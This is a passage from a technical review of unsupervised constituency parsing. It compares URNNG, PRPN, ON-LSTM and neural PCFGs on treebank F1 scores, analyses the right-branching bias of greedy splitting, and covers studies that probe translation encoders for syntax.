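Unlike PRPN and ON-LSTM, the unsupervised recurrent neural network grammar (URNNG) assigns a probability to the tree as well as the words. Kim, Rush and colleagues designed it to generate a sentence in steps, each of which either adds the next word to a stack or combines the top two items on the stack into a phrase. To generate *the cat sat* with the correct tree, it produces *the* and *cat*, combines them, produces *sat*, and combines again. Multiplying the probabilities of all these steps gives the joint probability of the sentence and its tree.

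The probability of the sentence alone is the sum of this quantity over every possible tree. A sentence of 20 words has about 1.8 billion binary trees, and since each step depends on all the earlier ones, there is no shortcut for adding them up. Kim, Rush and colleagues therefore trained a second network to propose trees. This inference network reads the whole sentence in both directions and gives every span a score. The probability it assigns to a tree rises with the total score of the tree's spans. Training then raises a lower bound on the log probability of the sentence:

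log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x, z)] + H(q)

Here x is the sentence, z is a tree, and q is the inference network's distribution over trees. E is the average over trees drawn from q, estimated during training from eight samples per sentence. The E term favours trees that make the sentence and its structure probable. The entropy H(q) is larger when the probability is spread over many trees, so it makes the network less likely to settle on one tree too soon. At test time, the inference network returns its most probable tree.

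The form of the inference network mattered because the generating model is so flexible that training it does little to favor real phrases. When Kim, Rush and colleagues tried an inference network that built trees one step at a time, it produced only left-branching trees, as RL-SPINN had. Scoring spans separately prevented this.

They compared URNNG with other models using corpus-level F1:

| Model | English | Chinese |
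|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| Right-branching trees | 34.8 | 20.6 |
| PRPN, published settings | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| PRPN, settings tuned again | 41.2 | 36.1 |
| URNNG | 40.7 | 29.1 |
| The same design, trained on treebank trees | 68.1 | 52.3 |

URNNG reads the entire sentence before choosing a tree and doesn't use greedy splitting, so it avoids two known weaknesses of PRPN. Yet it scored no higher than PRPN in English and 7 points lower in Chinese. The last row shows that the design can produce much better trees than it does when trained on text alone.

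URNNG's English trees were also heavily right-branching, with an F1 of 68.3 against right-branching trees and only 40.7 against the treebank. Two separately trained copies scored 92.3 against each other, but much of that agreement may come from their shared preference for right-branching trees. When the training text had no punctuation, URNNG failed to beat the right-branching tree. Its 6-point lead in the table is therefore weak evidence that it learned phrases from the words.

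PRPN's two rows differ by 8 points in English, although both use the same design. Kim, Rush and colleagues changed its size, initial weights, learning rate and similar settings, and used perplexity to decide when to stop training. Results in this field depend on who chooses the settings and what measure they use to choose them.

### Tuning on labelled trees

Most of these systems used treebank trees to choose settings or to decide when to stop training, although they were described as unsupervised. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) examined how much the systems gained from this and what a parser could learn by training on the same trees.

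Shi and colleagues tested PRPN, ON-LSTM, DIORA and the compound PCFG, a neural grammar by Kim, Dyer and Rush. The labelled trees came from the usual validation set of 1,700 Wall Street Journal sentences. In one condition, they ignored the trees and tuned each system on its own training measure, such as perplexity for PRPN and ON-LSTM. In the others, they tuned on F1 against the first 15, the first 55 or all 1,700 trees.

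The competing parser was Benepar, an existing supervised design that scores spans and learns to rank the correct tree above all others. It trained on 10 of 15 trees, 50 of 55, or 1,600 of 1,700, and used the rest for validation. Its initial word vectors came from an LSTM language model trained on unlabelled newspaper text.

Shi and colleagues also tried two ways of getting more out of so few trees. Subtree substitution swaps a constituent in one sentence for a constituent from another, whether or not the result is grammatical, until there are 10,000 training examples. In self-training, the finished parser assigns trees to unlabelled sentences, a new parser learns from those trees, and the process repeats five times. The table gives F1 on the WSJ test set without punctuation:

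| Labelled trees | PRPN | ON-LSTM | DIORA | Compound PCFG | Supervised parser | Supervised, with substitution | Supervised, with substitution and self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.4 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 39.2 | – | – | – |
| 15 | 44.6 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 44.7 | 51.1 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 44.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

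Tuning on 15 trees was about as good as tuning on 1,700. Compared with using no trees, it raised PRPN and DIORA by 1 or 2 points and ON-LSTM by 12.5, which moved ON-LSTM from the lowest score of the four systems to the highest. The scores of ON-LSTM's second and third layers differ by about that much, so choosing the wrong layer would be enough to cause such a loss.

On its own, the supervised parser needed 55 trees to beat every unsupervised system, but with substitution it needed 15. The comparison at 15 trees is close, and self-training could have helped the other systems too. Shi and colleagues checked this on another part of the treebank, Section 24. After five rounds of self-training, the supervised parser with substitution kept its lead over ON-LSTM, rising from 53.3 to 56.6 while ON-LSTM rose from 50.2 to 52.1.

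It does have the advantage of learning the treebank's conventions from its examples, and unlike the other four systems it can return flat phrases. Neither requires knowing more English. With 1,700 trees, it scored 85.1, slightly above the ceiling for binary trees. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that unsupervised parsers may produce good trees that clash with the treebank's style, and suggest testing the parsers on practical tasks as well.

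Vocabulary size was another easily overlooked choice. The compound PCFG scored 39.2 in Shi and colleagues' experiments, far below its published result of about 55. The only major difference was that they kept all 35,000 words, whereas Kim, Dyer and Rush kept the 10,000 most frequent and replaced the rest with one symbol. About 80% of the replaced words are nouns or adjectives, so the symbol gives the model a rough hint about parts of speech.

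The paper proposes two protocols for later work, and recommends comparing systems only within the same one:

1. Choose settings and models by measures that need no labelled trees, such as perplexity or the agreement between separately trained copies.
2. Use as few labelled trees as possible, and compare the system with a supervised parser trained on exactly those trees.

The first protocol is harder to follow than it sounds, because likelihood can be a poor guide to tree quality. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, trained eight copies of each of five neural grammars and checked whether copies that gave a sentence a higher likelihood also gave it a better tree. The average rank correlation was close to zero (between −0.01 and 0.11). Over a whole set of sentences, likelihood distinguished good models from bad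 ones early in training, but less well later. The result may not hold for PRPN or ON-LSTM, which are not grammars.

Shi and colleagues' results are a serious objection to using the published systems to parse a language without a treebank. With 55 annotated sentences, training a supervised parser on them worked better than using them to tune an unsupervised one, although the reverse was true with fewer than 15. The objection is weaker if the question is whether a network learned phrases from text. Tuning on labelled trees never changes the network's weights, so an ON-LSTM that scores 52 must have got its structure from its design and the text it read. But tuning does affect how typical that network is. The results support the claim that some language models of this kind contain phrase structure in a readable form, but not that language modelling reliably produces it.

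### Where unsupervised parsing stands in 2025 and 2026

The best scores now come from systems that model trees directly, and PRPN and ON-LSTM are well behind. Many of the newer systems are neural versions of a probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG. Such a grammar has rules such as A → B C, which allows a phrase of type A to consist of a B followed by a C. Each rule has a probability, and a tree's probability is the product of its rules' probabilities. Since a rule's probability depends only on the symbol being expanded, a program can add up the probabilities of all the trees for a sentence exactly, which was impossible for URNNG. In a neural PCFG, a network calculates the rule probabilities. The compound PCFG also adjusts them for each sentence.

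Much of the progress since 2019 came from using more symbols. The simple neural PCFG of 2023 averaged 51.1 with 128 phrase symbols and 65.1 with 4,096. In 2026, Yamaki and colleagues reached 64.6 with Hol-PCFG, a grammar that replaces most of the network with a fixed formula. Its scores vary much less between runs.

Other methods draw on pretrained language models. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each training sentence, on the theory that constituents tend to survive rewording. Rewording *the cat sat on the mat* as *on the mat, the cat was sitting* keeps *the cat* and *on the mat* intact, but not *sat on*. Their measure gives more weight to strings that recur across paraphrases of one sentence and are rare elsewhere. Choosing the tree with the highest total weight gave an F1 of 58.3 in English. Training neural grammars to prefer such trees gave up to 66.9 on the test set, and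 Hol-PCFG reached 68.1 with the same method. GPT-4o-mini scored only 36.2 when asked to write the trees itself, below the right-branching tree. It was a small model from July 2024, so this result doesn't show what current models can do.

Two systems have passed 70 F1 by reusing the trees of earlier unsupervised parsers. Shayegh and colleagues counted how many of their seven parsers proposed each span, then searched for the binary tree with the highest total count. This works because the parsers make different mistakes. Three of them each scored about 60 F1 against the treebank, but only 56 to 64 when compared with one another. Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, found that many symbols in neural grammars are wasted because they end up with nearly identical rules. Their redesigned grammar scored 70.2 with only 90 phrase symbols, but it relied on guidance from three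 earlier parsers. Without guidance, a version with 30 symbols averaged 46.2.

The scores below are all for the WSJ test set, averaged by sentence, without punctuation or trivial spans.

| System | Help beyond the training text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching trees | none | 39.5 |
| ON-LSTM, five reruns | none | 44.3 |
| Neural PCFG, five reruns | none | 51.0 |
| Compound PCFG, five reruns | none | 55.5 |
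| Hol-PCFG | none | 64.6 |
| Simple neural PCFG | none | 65.1 |
| Hol-PCFG with paraphrases | GPT-4o-mini | 68.1 |
| Park and Kim's grammar | trees from three unsupervised parsers | 70.2 |
| Shayegh and colleagues' combination | trees from seven unsupervised parsers | 70.4 |
| Best possible binary trees | the treebank | 84.3 |

By these rules, ON-LSTM scores about 5 points above the right-branching tree in the reruns and 8 or 9 points above it in the earlier papers. The best grammars trained on text alone score about 25 points above that tree. Newspaper text therefore contains far more evidence about phrases than the recurrent models' split scores reflect, although the networks may hold some of that evidence in another form.

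Recent tables can still be misleading about the older models. Yamaki and colleagues list PRPN below the right-branching tree, using its score of 37.4 from the replication, which counted punctuation. Their table also omits both systems that scored above 70.

Researchers also still tune parsers on labelled data. Shayegh and colleagues' method of combining trees from seven parsers has no settings to tune, but they note that all seven parsers had used a labelled validation set. Yamaki and colleagues tuned Hol-PCFG on English and then used the same settings for ten other languages, where it averaged 46.4 against 21.3 for right-branching trees. This is closer to working without a treebank, and the gap between the English and the other scores gives some idea of how much easier English has become after years of work on one test set.

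## How the tree-building algorithm affects the score

The F1 scores of PRPN and ON-LSTM depend on both the networks' split scores and greedy splitting, the program that turns those scores into trees. When Dyer and colleagues replaced ON-LSTM with an ordinary LSTM but kept the program, F1 on the WSJ test set barely changed. Mirroring the program's splitting rule while keeping the ordinary LSTM lowered F1 by 13 points.

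### Split scores from an ordinary LSTM

An ordinary LSTM has no ordered units, but its forget gates still control how much of the old memory it keeps at each word. Dyer and colleagues added up the gates' values at each word to measure how much the network was forgetting. They took a low total to mean a division high in the tree, which is the same linking assumption that ON-LSTM makes, although an ordinary LSTM is not designed for parsing.

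Their network had two layers of 950 units and about as many weights as ON-LSTM, and they trained it on the same text. The network was a slightly better language model than ON-LSTM, with a test perplexity of 54.6 against 56.2. The table compares its F1 with the published scores of ON-LSTM's best layer.

| Source of the split scores | Splitting rule | WSJ10 | WSJ test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | usual | 65.1 | 47.7 |
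| LSTM, layer 1 | usual | 58.4 | 43.7 |
| LSTM, layer 2 | usual | 58.4 | 45.1 |
| LSTM, both layers | usual | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| LSTM, layer 1 | mirrored | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| LSTM, layer 2 | mirrored | 47.4 | 35.1 |
| LSTM, both layers | mirrored | 46.3 | 33.8 |

On the WSJ test set, the ordinary LSTM and ON-LSTM were 0.7 points apart, less than the variation between separately trained copies of ON-LSTM. The ordinary LSTM trailed by 5 points on short sentences. But with the usual rule, it beat the right-branching tree (39.8) using scores from any of its layers, while ON-LSTM did so with only one of its three. So a language model doesn't need ordered units to reach an F1 in the high forties on full-length sentences.

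The usual rule puts the highest-scoring word at the start of the right-hand part. The mirrored rule puts it at the end of the left-hand part:

(((words before i) word i) (words after i))

With this rule, every version of the LSTM scored below the right-branching tree. However, some of the drop occurs because the mirrored rule also moves the division from just before the word to just after it. The correct scores for the cat sentence are *cat* 2, *sat* 5, *on* 4, *the* 3 and *mat* 2. The mirrored rule turns them into (((the cat) sat) (on (the mat))), which groups the verb with the subject and has an F1 of 75. The 13-point drop therefore reflects both the rule's direction and the reading of each score at the wrong gap.

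### Trees that greedy splitting cannot build

Some trees are out of reach for greedy splitting, whatever scores the network produces. Dyer and colleagues' example is

((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))

The program separates *some trees* from the rest of the sentence only if *grow* has the highest score. *Grow* then also has the highest score within *grow branches leftwards*, so the program splits it off next and gets (grow (branches leftwards)). No set of scores can therefore produce the tree ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)).

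The program can't build any tree whose brackets contain the sequence )((, a closing bracket followed directly by two opening ones. This sequence occurs when a constituent of two or more words comes right before a larger one that itself begins with a constituent of two or more words. For example, the program can't build the tree for *the cat sat down and slept* if *sat down* is a constituent inside the verb phrase *sat down and slept*. It can build the tree for *they grow branches leftwards*, because it can split off the single word *they* by giving it the highest score, and the other scores then determine the rest.

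We can count the trees that remain. Let a(n) be the number that the program can build for *n* words, with a(1) = a(2) = 1. For longer strings, there are three cases:

- The first word splits off, and the other n − 1 words can form a(n − 1) trees.
- The last word splits off, and again there are a(n − 1) trees.
- Word *k* in the middle has the highest score. The k − 1 words before it can form a(k − 1) trees, word *k* stands alone, and the n − k words after it can form a(n − k) trees.

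Adding these up gives

a(n) = 2a(n − 1) + Σ a(k − 1) × a(n − k), for k from 3 to n − 1

For five words, this is 2 × 5 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 13. The sum has to start at 3 because a split at word 2 separates word 1, then word 2, then the rest, and the first case already includes those trees. Dyer and colleagues start the sum at 2, which gives three trees for three words when only two exist. The corrected formula gives 1, 1, 2, 5, 13 and 35 trees for one to six words, which matches the entry they cite in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), *A082582*.

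| Words | Binary trees | Trees greedy splitting can build | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| 6 | 42 | 35 | 83% |
| 10 | 4,862 | 2,327 | 48% |
| 20 | 1,767,263,190 | 172,431,935 | 10% |

These shares overstate the effect on F1, because F1 gives credit for individual spans. In the example about trees, the program can still find *some trees* and one of the other two constituents, for an F1 of 67. The missing trees are a more serious problem for the claim that greedy splitting reveals whatever structure the network has learned, because a network could have exactly the right scores for the example sentence and still receive a wrong tree.

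### The preference for right-branching trees

Greedy splitting also favours some of the trees that it can build. Suppose that a network has learned nothing, so every order of its split scores is equally likely. In a string of three words, each word has the highest score a third of the time:

- If it is word 1, the program splits off word 1 and returns (1 (2 3)).
- If it is word 2, the program divides just before word 2, which also gives (1 (2 3)).
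- If it is word 3, the program returns ((1 2) 3).

So the tree is right-branching two times in three, although the scores have no preference.

The same reasoning works for longer sentences. The last *m* words form a constituent if the highest score among them and the word before them belongs to that preceding word or to the first of the *m*. With random scores, the probability of this is 2/(*m* + 1). The first *m* words form a constituent only if the word after them outscores them all, which has a probability of 1/(*m* + 1). A phrase at the end of a sentence is therefore twice as likely to appear as one of the same length at the start. In the cat sentence, random scores produce *the mat* with probability 2/3 and *the cat* with probability 1/3. If all 42 trees were equally likely, both probabilities would be 1/3.

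Dyer and colleagues simulated the effect on F1. On the WSJ test set, trees drawn with equal probability had an average F1 of 18.3. Random scores gave 19.9 with the usual rule and 16.8 with the mirrored one. On WSJ10, the three figures were 33.7, 37.5 and 31.6. Mirroring the rule therefore lowers F1 by about 3 points on full-length sentences when the scores are random, much less than the 13 points that the LSTM lost. The rest of that loss may come from reading the scores at the wrong gaps, or the rule's direction may matter more when the scores contain some information.

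### Scoring gaps or spans instead

Both defects arise because the highest-scoring word stays inside one of the two new parts and determines the next division there as well. Dyer and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. One is to score the gaps between words, since a gap used for a division lies outside both new parts. The other is to score every possible span, as URNNG's inference network does. Either method can produce any binary tree. Supervised parsers already used both, but Dyer and colleagues saw no obvious quantity in an ordinary language model to use as a score for gaps or spans.

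Du and colleagues treated each word's score in ON-LSTM as the score of the gap before that word, so the program ignores the score of the first word in each part. For the sentence about trees, the correct scores are *trees* 2, *grow* 4, *branches* 2 and *leftwards* 3. After the program splits the sentence before *grow*, the gap before *leftwards* has the highest remaining score, and the program correctly returns ((grow branches) leftwards).

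The change matters most when a network has learned a little. Suppose that it reliably gives *sat* the highest score in the cat sentence, and that the other scores are random. Splitting by words always gives ((the cat) (sat (on the mat))), with only the grouping inside *on the mat* left to chance, and the average F1 is 92. Splitting by gaps finds *the cat* and *sat on the mat* but divides the verb phrase at random, and the average is 71. If all the scores are random, the averages are about 48 for words and 40 for gaps. English verbs and prepositions usually group with what follows them, so under the word-based rule, one correct score for such a word produces two correct divisions.

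Du and colleagues ran both rules on the same networks. Their last measure is the number of words that are the left member of a pair in the tree, divided by the number that are the right member. It is above 1 for right-leaning trees.

| Split scores | Splitting rule | WSJ10 | WSJ test set | Left-hand words per right-hand word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, trained on text | by words | 69.5 | 44.2 | 2.09 |
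| ON-LSTM, trained on text | by gaps | 63.2 | 39.0 | 1.08 |
| Gate trained on treebank trees | by words | 65.7 | 45.5 | 5.07 |
| Gate trained on treebank trees | by gaps | 77.6 | 61.3 | 2.81 |
| Binary reference trees | – | 88.1 | 85.6 | 2.92 |

Without the word-based rule, ON-LSTM scored 5 points lower on the WSJ test set and no longer beat the right-branching tree, even though Du and colleagues reported its best layer. Its trees showed almost no bias toward right-branching. Most of the bias that had made them resemble English trees came from the tree-building algorithm.

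For the gate trained on treebank trees, the word-based rule instead lowered the score by 16 points. That gate's scores already placed the lower divisions fairly well, but the rule overrode them and produced trees that leaned much too far to the right. The score of the sentence's first word, which only the word-based rule uses, may also have contributed.

Du and colleagues' result considerably weakens the evidence from PRPN and ON-LSTM but doesn't eliminate it. ON-LSTM's unbiased trees scored 39.0, about 20 points above random ones, so the network's scores do contain information about phrases. However, they don't show that the network found more constituents than a rule that ignores the words.

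### Adding the bias on purpose

In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) used gap splitting on transformers to avoid the bias of the word-based rule. They took eight trained models (two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet) and compared neighbouring words by either their hidden states or their attention patterns, which are the weights the model assigns to the other words when it processes each word. The more two neighbours differed, the higher the split score of the gap between them. Kim, Choi and colleagues did no further training, but they used treebank trees to choose the layer, the attention pattern and the measure of difference.

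The models' F1 on the WSJ test set ranged from 32.4 to 40.1. Right-branching trees scored 39.4, and only the smaller XLNet beat them. XLNet networks with random weights scored about 20, so training improved the score.

They then added a right-branching preference by raising the split scores near the start of the sentence:

new score = dᵢ + λ × average(d) × (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

Here dᵢ is the score of gap *i*, *m* is the number of gaps, and λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = 1.5, the first gap gained one and a half times the sentence's average score, the last gap gained nothing, and the others fell in between. F1 rose by 3 to 10 points, and all eight models beat the right-branching tree. The larger version of BERT rose from 34.2 to 44.4.

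The addition depends only on position and the average score, so it contains no information about which words belong together. Kim, Choi and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the models' own scores don't properly reflect English's tendency to branch right. An advantage of their method is that anyone can set λ to zero and see the result without the addition, whereas the preference added by greedy splitting by words is hidden.

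### Separating the algorithm, the feature and the model

Dyer and colleagues' mirrored rule works only for algorithms that have a left-hand and a right-hand version. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, developed a test that works for any method. They reversed the word order of English, which turns *the cat sat on the mat* into *mat the on sat cat the*, and reversed the reference trees too. They defined the branching gap as F1 on English minus F1 on reversed English. The gap should be close to zero for a method with no branching preference and is positive for a method that prefers right-branching trees.

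They measured three possible sources of bias. To test the algorithm, they replaced the split scores with random numbers. To test the feature, the kind of internal value the scores come from, they filled the hidden states or attention patterns with random numbers and used an unbiased algorithm. To test the model, they trained new networks on ordinary and reversed text and used an unbiased algorithm and feature. All figures are corpus-level F1.

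| Source tested | Version | English | Reversed English | Branching gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | gap splitting | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 |
| Algorithm | greedy splitting by words | – | – | +3.22 |
| Algorithm | MART | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
| Feature | hidden states | 18.39 | 18.29 | +0.10 |
| Feature | attention to all words | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 |
| Feature | attention to earlier words only | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 |
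| Model | BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| Model | GPT-2 | 23.85 | 26.09 | −2.24 |
| Model | LSTM | 28.72 | 26.22 | +2.50 |

The gap of 3.22 for greedy splitting is close to the difference of 3.1 between Dyer and colleagues' simulated rules. This is expected, because reversing the sentences has the same effect as reversing the rule when the scores are random.

MART, an algorithm that other researchers had used to extract trees from BERT, was much more biased. Given random scores instead of a language model's, its F1 on English was 26.1, about 8 points above random trees. When Li, Liu and colleagues combined it with a trained BERT, it scored 35.8 on English and 19.5 on reversed English. Anyone who saw only the English score would greatly overestimate BERT's contribution.

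Attention restricted to earlier words creates a less obvious bias, which occurs even with random weights and an unbiased algorithm. In a model such as GPT-2, the first word can attend only to itself, while the second divides its attention between two words, so their patterns differ a lot. The twentieth and twenty-first words both spread their attention over about twenty words, so their patterns are more alike. Split scores based on these differences tend to be highest near the start of the sentence, which produces right-branching trees. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Kim, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 results used this kind of attention, so choosing gap splitting did not remove every preference from their method.

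However, the biases of the parts don't simply add up. Kim, Choi and colleagues' complete method had a gap of −5.20 with a trained GPT-2, meaning it parsed reversed English better. A test with random values shows a feature's bias before training, but training can change or reverse that bias.

The evidence for bias in the models themselves is weak. BERT, which uses the words on both sides, had almost no gap. GPT-2 and the LSTM had larger gaps with opposite signs, but the scores of separately trained copies of GPT-2 already varied by about 1.5 points on ordinary English. It is also debatable whether such a gap counts as bias, because a model that reads reversed English from left to right has a different prediction task. It sees *mat the on* before *sat*, and some of the difference may reflect what is easier to learn from text in that order.

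Random or neutral scores can reveal biases in other kinds of search too. *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing* (2019) concerns trees that connect the parts of a whole text. It tested a beam search, which keeps only a limited number of partial trees at each step, with a scoring model that favored no tree over another. The search returned left-branching trees too often, and this bias grew with sequence length. Right-branching groups take longer to complete, so the search has more chances to discard them.

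### Preferences from the model and from the data

A trained parser may favour right-branching trees because of its design or because it learned the preference from English. Ishii and Miyao (2023) distinguished these as inherent bias and bias from the data. According to Arps and colleagues' summary, Ishii and Miyao trained PRPN, URNNG and DIORA on English, on Japanese, and on altered versions of the data that minimised any preference for one branching direction. If a model still favours right-branching trees when its training data does not, the preference must come from the model or its algorithm.

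PRPN and URNNG had a right-branching bias, while DIORA had little bias in either direction. We would expect this bias in PRPN because it uses greedy splitting. URNNG doesn't, so its bias must come from another part of its design or training. This bias makes it harder to attribute the strong resemblance between URNNG's English trees and right-branching trees to learning. It also means that replacing greedy splitting would not remove the bias from every model.

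*Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) applies Ishii and Miyao's distinction. It trains a grammar on trees from several different unsupervised parsers, on the theory that their inherent biases will cancel out while the structures they all learned from the data will remain. Different kinds of parser did overlap less with each other than copies of the same kind. But parsers can disagree for many reasons, so low overlap alone doesn't show that their branching biases are opposed.

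Even the direction of a model's branching bias can vary between training runs, so a single run is not enough to establish the bias of a design. Arps and colleagues trained GPST, a transformer that builds trees from span representations, three times on the same English text with different random starting weights. The trees from the first run had an F1 of 16.4 against left-branching trees and 21.0 against right-branching ones. The scores were 29.9 and 14.1 for the second run, and 39.8 and 11.5 for the third. None of these is extreme, but the first run's trees leaned slightly to the right and the third's clearly to the left.

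The mean branching factor also describes the lean. Li, Corona and colleagues (2022) calculated it for trees of image captions in *Re-evaluating the Need for Multimodal Signals in Unsupervised Grammar Induction*. It is the number of words in the right-hand part of a constituent divided by the number in the left-hand part, averaged over all constituents longer than one word. In the correct tree for the cat sentence, the five ratios are 4/2, 1/1, 3/1, 2/1 and 1/1, which average 1.8. A right-branching tree for the same sentence averages 3, and a left-branching tree about 0.46.

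Two compound PCFGs, one trained on captions alone and one that also used the images, averaged 3.4. A third, which used a large language model's representation of each caption, averaged 2.5. The third is the least right-branching by Li, Corona and colleagues' own formula, although they describe it as the most.

They treat 1 as the boundary between the two directions, which is also slightly misleading. For three words, the right-branching tree has a factor of 1.5 and the left-branching tree 0.75, so an equal mixture averages 1.125, because large ratios raise the average more than their inverses lower it. Du and colleagues' count of left-hand and right-hand words avoids this if we pool the words of all the trees before dividing, because an equal mixture then gives exactly 1. Neither measure compares the trees with reference trees, so a model can have the same average lean as English with all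 its phrases in the wrong places.

GPT-2's better score on reversed English may not reflect a fixed preference of transformers, because the same design can have opposite preferences on artificial and natural text. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on 192 artificial languages that differed only in word order, and the models predicted left-branching languages more easily. Models trained on natural languages showed no clear preference at 5 megabytes of text, and at 1,000 megabytes they most easily predicted languages with English's subject–verb–object order. Arzt and colleagues attribute the preferences on natural languages to the training data, and suggest that the left-branching preference may partly result from the artificial grammar, whose sentences have no meaning. They measured perplexity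 and did not induce trees, so their results don't show which way an induced tree will lean.

### When a directional bias is acceptable

Dyer and colleagues accept biased algorithms when the aim is to build a better parser, writing that language-specific biases are then "certainly on the table". A parser for English text can reasonably use the fact that English phrases tend to branch to the right, and Kim, Choi and colleagues' adjustment shows that doing so can raise the score by up to 10 points. Dyer and colleagues ask only that researchers state this aim and don't compare such parsers with models meant to show how structure can be learned from text.

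The benefit depends on knowing the branching direction in advance. In Li, Liu and colleagues' tests with random scores, the preference raised MART's F1 by 8 points in English but lowered it by 8 on the German treebank, to 9.0, compared with 17.0 for random trees.

For questions about learning, a bias toward one branching direction could still be defensible if the model learned that direction from text and then preferred trees of that kind. Children may have a similar ability. Linguists have proposed that they set something like a switch for whether the main word of a phrase comes first or last, and Dyer and colleagues cite evidence that infants recognise the word-order patterns of their language before they know its words. In greedy splitting, however, the programmers chose the direction when they decided which side of the split the highest-scoring word should go on.

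## Trees from translation models

Translation may teach a network more about phrases than predicting the next word does. Tran and Bisk (2018), in *Inducing Grammars with and for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example *The boy sitting next to the girls ordered a coffee*. English uses *ordered* with both singular and plural subjects, but German uses *bestellte* for the singular and *bestellten* for the plural. To choose correctly, a translation model has to connect the verb with *the boy* rather than *the girls*, which is closer to it. Some researchers have looked for this knowledge by training a second network to produce parse trees from a translation model's internal states. Others have built a tree-forming component into the translation model.

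### Parse trees from a frozen encoder

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained one recurrent model to translate English into French and another to translate it into German. Neither model used attention, so the decoder received only the encoder's final states as a summary of the sentence. They then kept the encoder's weights fixed and replaced the decoder with a new one, trained to write each sentence's tree as a string of brackets and labels. The training data was about 8.2 million English sentences with trees, 162,000 from treebanks and the rest from an automatic parser.

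A decoder with that much training will learn a lot about English trees whatever encoder it uses. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with encoders from two networks that had only learned to copy their input, one from normal English sentences and one from sentences with their word order scrambled. Copying requires little or no syntax, so these encoders provide a lower bound. For an upper bound, they trained a whole network, encoder included, to turn sentences into trees.

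| Original task of the encoder | Labelled F1 | Sentences scored (of 2,416) | Labelled F1, 569 shared sentences | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying scrambled English | 46.6 | 818 | 58.7 | 34.4 |
| Copying English | 59.4 | 796 | 70.9 | 31.3 |
| Translating into German | 80.3 | 974 | 85.4 | 17.1 |
| Translating into French | 79.3 | 1,093 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| Parsing | 89.6 | 2,362 | 93.8 | 11.5 |

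These F1 scores are labelled, so a span counts only if its phrase name is also right. For the translation encoders, they cover fewer than half of the sentences in the WSJ test set, because the decoders often produced trees with too many or too few words. The 569 sentences that all five systems could handle averaged 12.5 words, compared with 23.5 in the full test set. The edit distance is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or rename to correct a tree. It covers nearly every sentence, and by this measure too the translation encoders are much closer to the parser than to the copying networks.

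A copying encoder can score low and still retain the information needed to build the tree. The network that copied normal English had a BLEU score of 89, so its final states contained nearly the whole sentence. As Shi and colleagues point out, one could recover the sentence from those states and give it to an ordinary parser. Their experiment therefore measures how easily a decoder can get a tree from the encoder's states, which is much easier when the encoder was trained to translate than when it was trained to copy.

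The translation encoders' trees still lacked some detail. For most types of error, the French encoder's trees had between one and three times as many wrong brackets as the parser's trees. Errors that began with a wrong part of speech were the exception, at more than 16 times as common. In one sentence, the decoder labeled *beyond* as an adverb instead of a preposition, so the tree lost the prepositional phrase. On the shared sentences, part-of-speech mistakes caused nearly one wrong bracket per sentence, while wrongly attached prepositional phrases caused about one for every three sentences.

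This method extracts trees with supervision rather than inducing them, because the new decoder learned from reference trees which phrases exist, what they are called and how they usually combine. The comparison with copying encoders shows that translation contributes something, but we can't tell how much of an F1 of 80 comes from the encoder rather than the decoder.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, show that a classifier can predict syntactic labels fairly accurately even from an untrained network. They trained classifiers to predict each word's supertag, a detailed label for how the word can combine with its neighbours, from an LSTM's hidden states. With all the labelled data, a classifier reached about 85% accuracy on an untrained LSTM with random weights, compared with 92% on a translation encoder and 72% from always choosing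 a word's most frequent tag. With 1% of the labelled data, accuracy on the untrained network fell to about 62%, no better than choosing the most frequent tag, but accuracy on the translation encoder was still 81%. Zhang and Bowman suggest that with enough labelled data, a classifier can memorise which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. Supervised extraction is therefore more convincing when it uses few labelled examples, but the tree decoders had millions.

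### The effect of the target language

The French and German encoders had similar scores, which suggests that the target language makes little difference. Chang and Rafferty tested this more thoroughly with a United Nations collection of about 11 million sentences, each available in six languages, so they could change the target language without changing the English text. The targets were Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, plus English as a copying task.

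Across the five foreign languages, accuracy at predicting the names of the constituents above each word varied by less than 2%. The encoders also did well and badly on the same types of constituent, with correlations above 0.98. The copying encoder was the only one that didn't consistently beat a rule that chose the most frequent label for each word. Translation quality varied much more, from a BLEU score of 25 for Chinese to 56 for Spanish. BLEU scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but a range this wide suggests most of the difference in quality had causes other than how well the encoder learned syntax.

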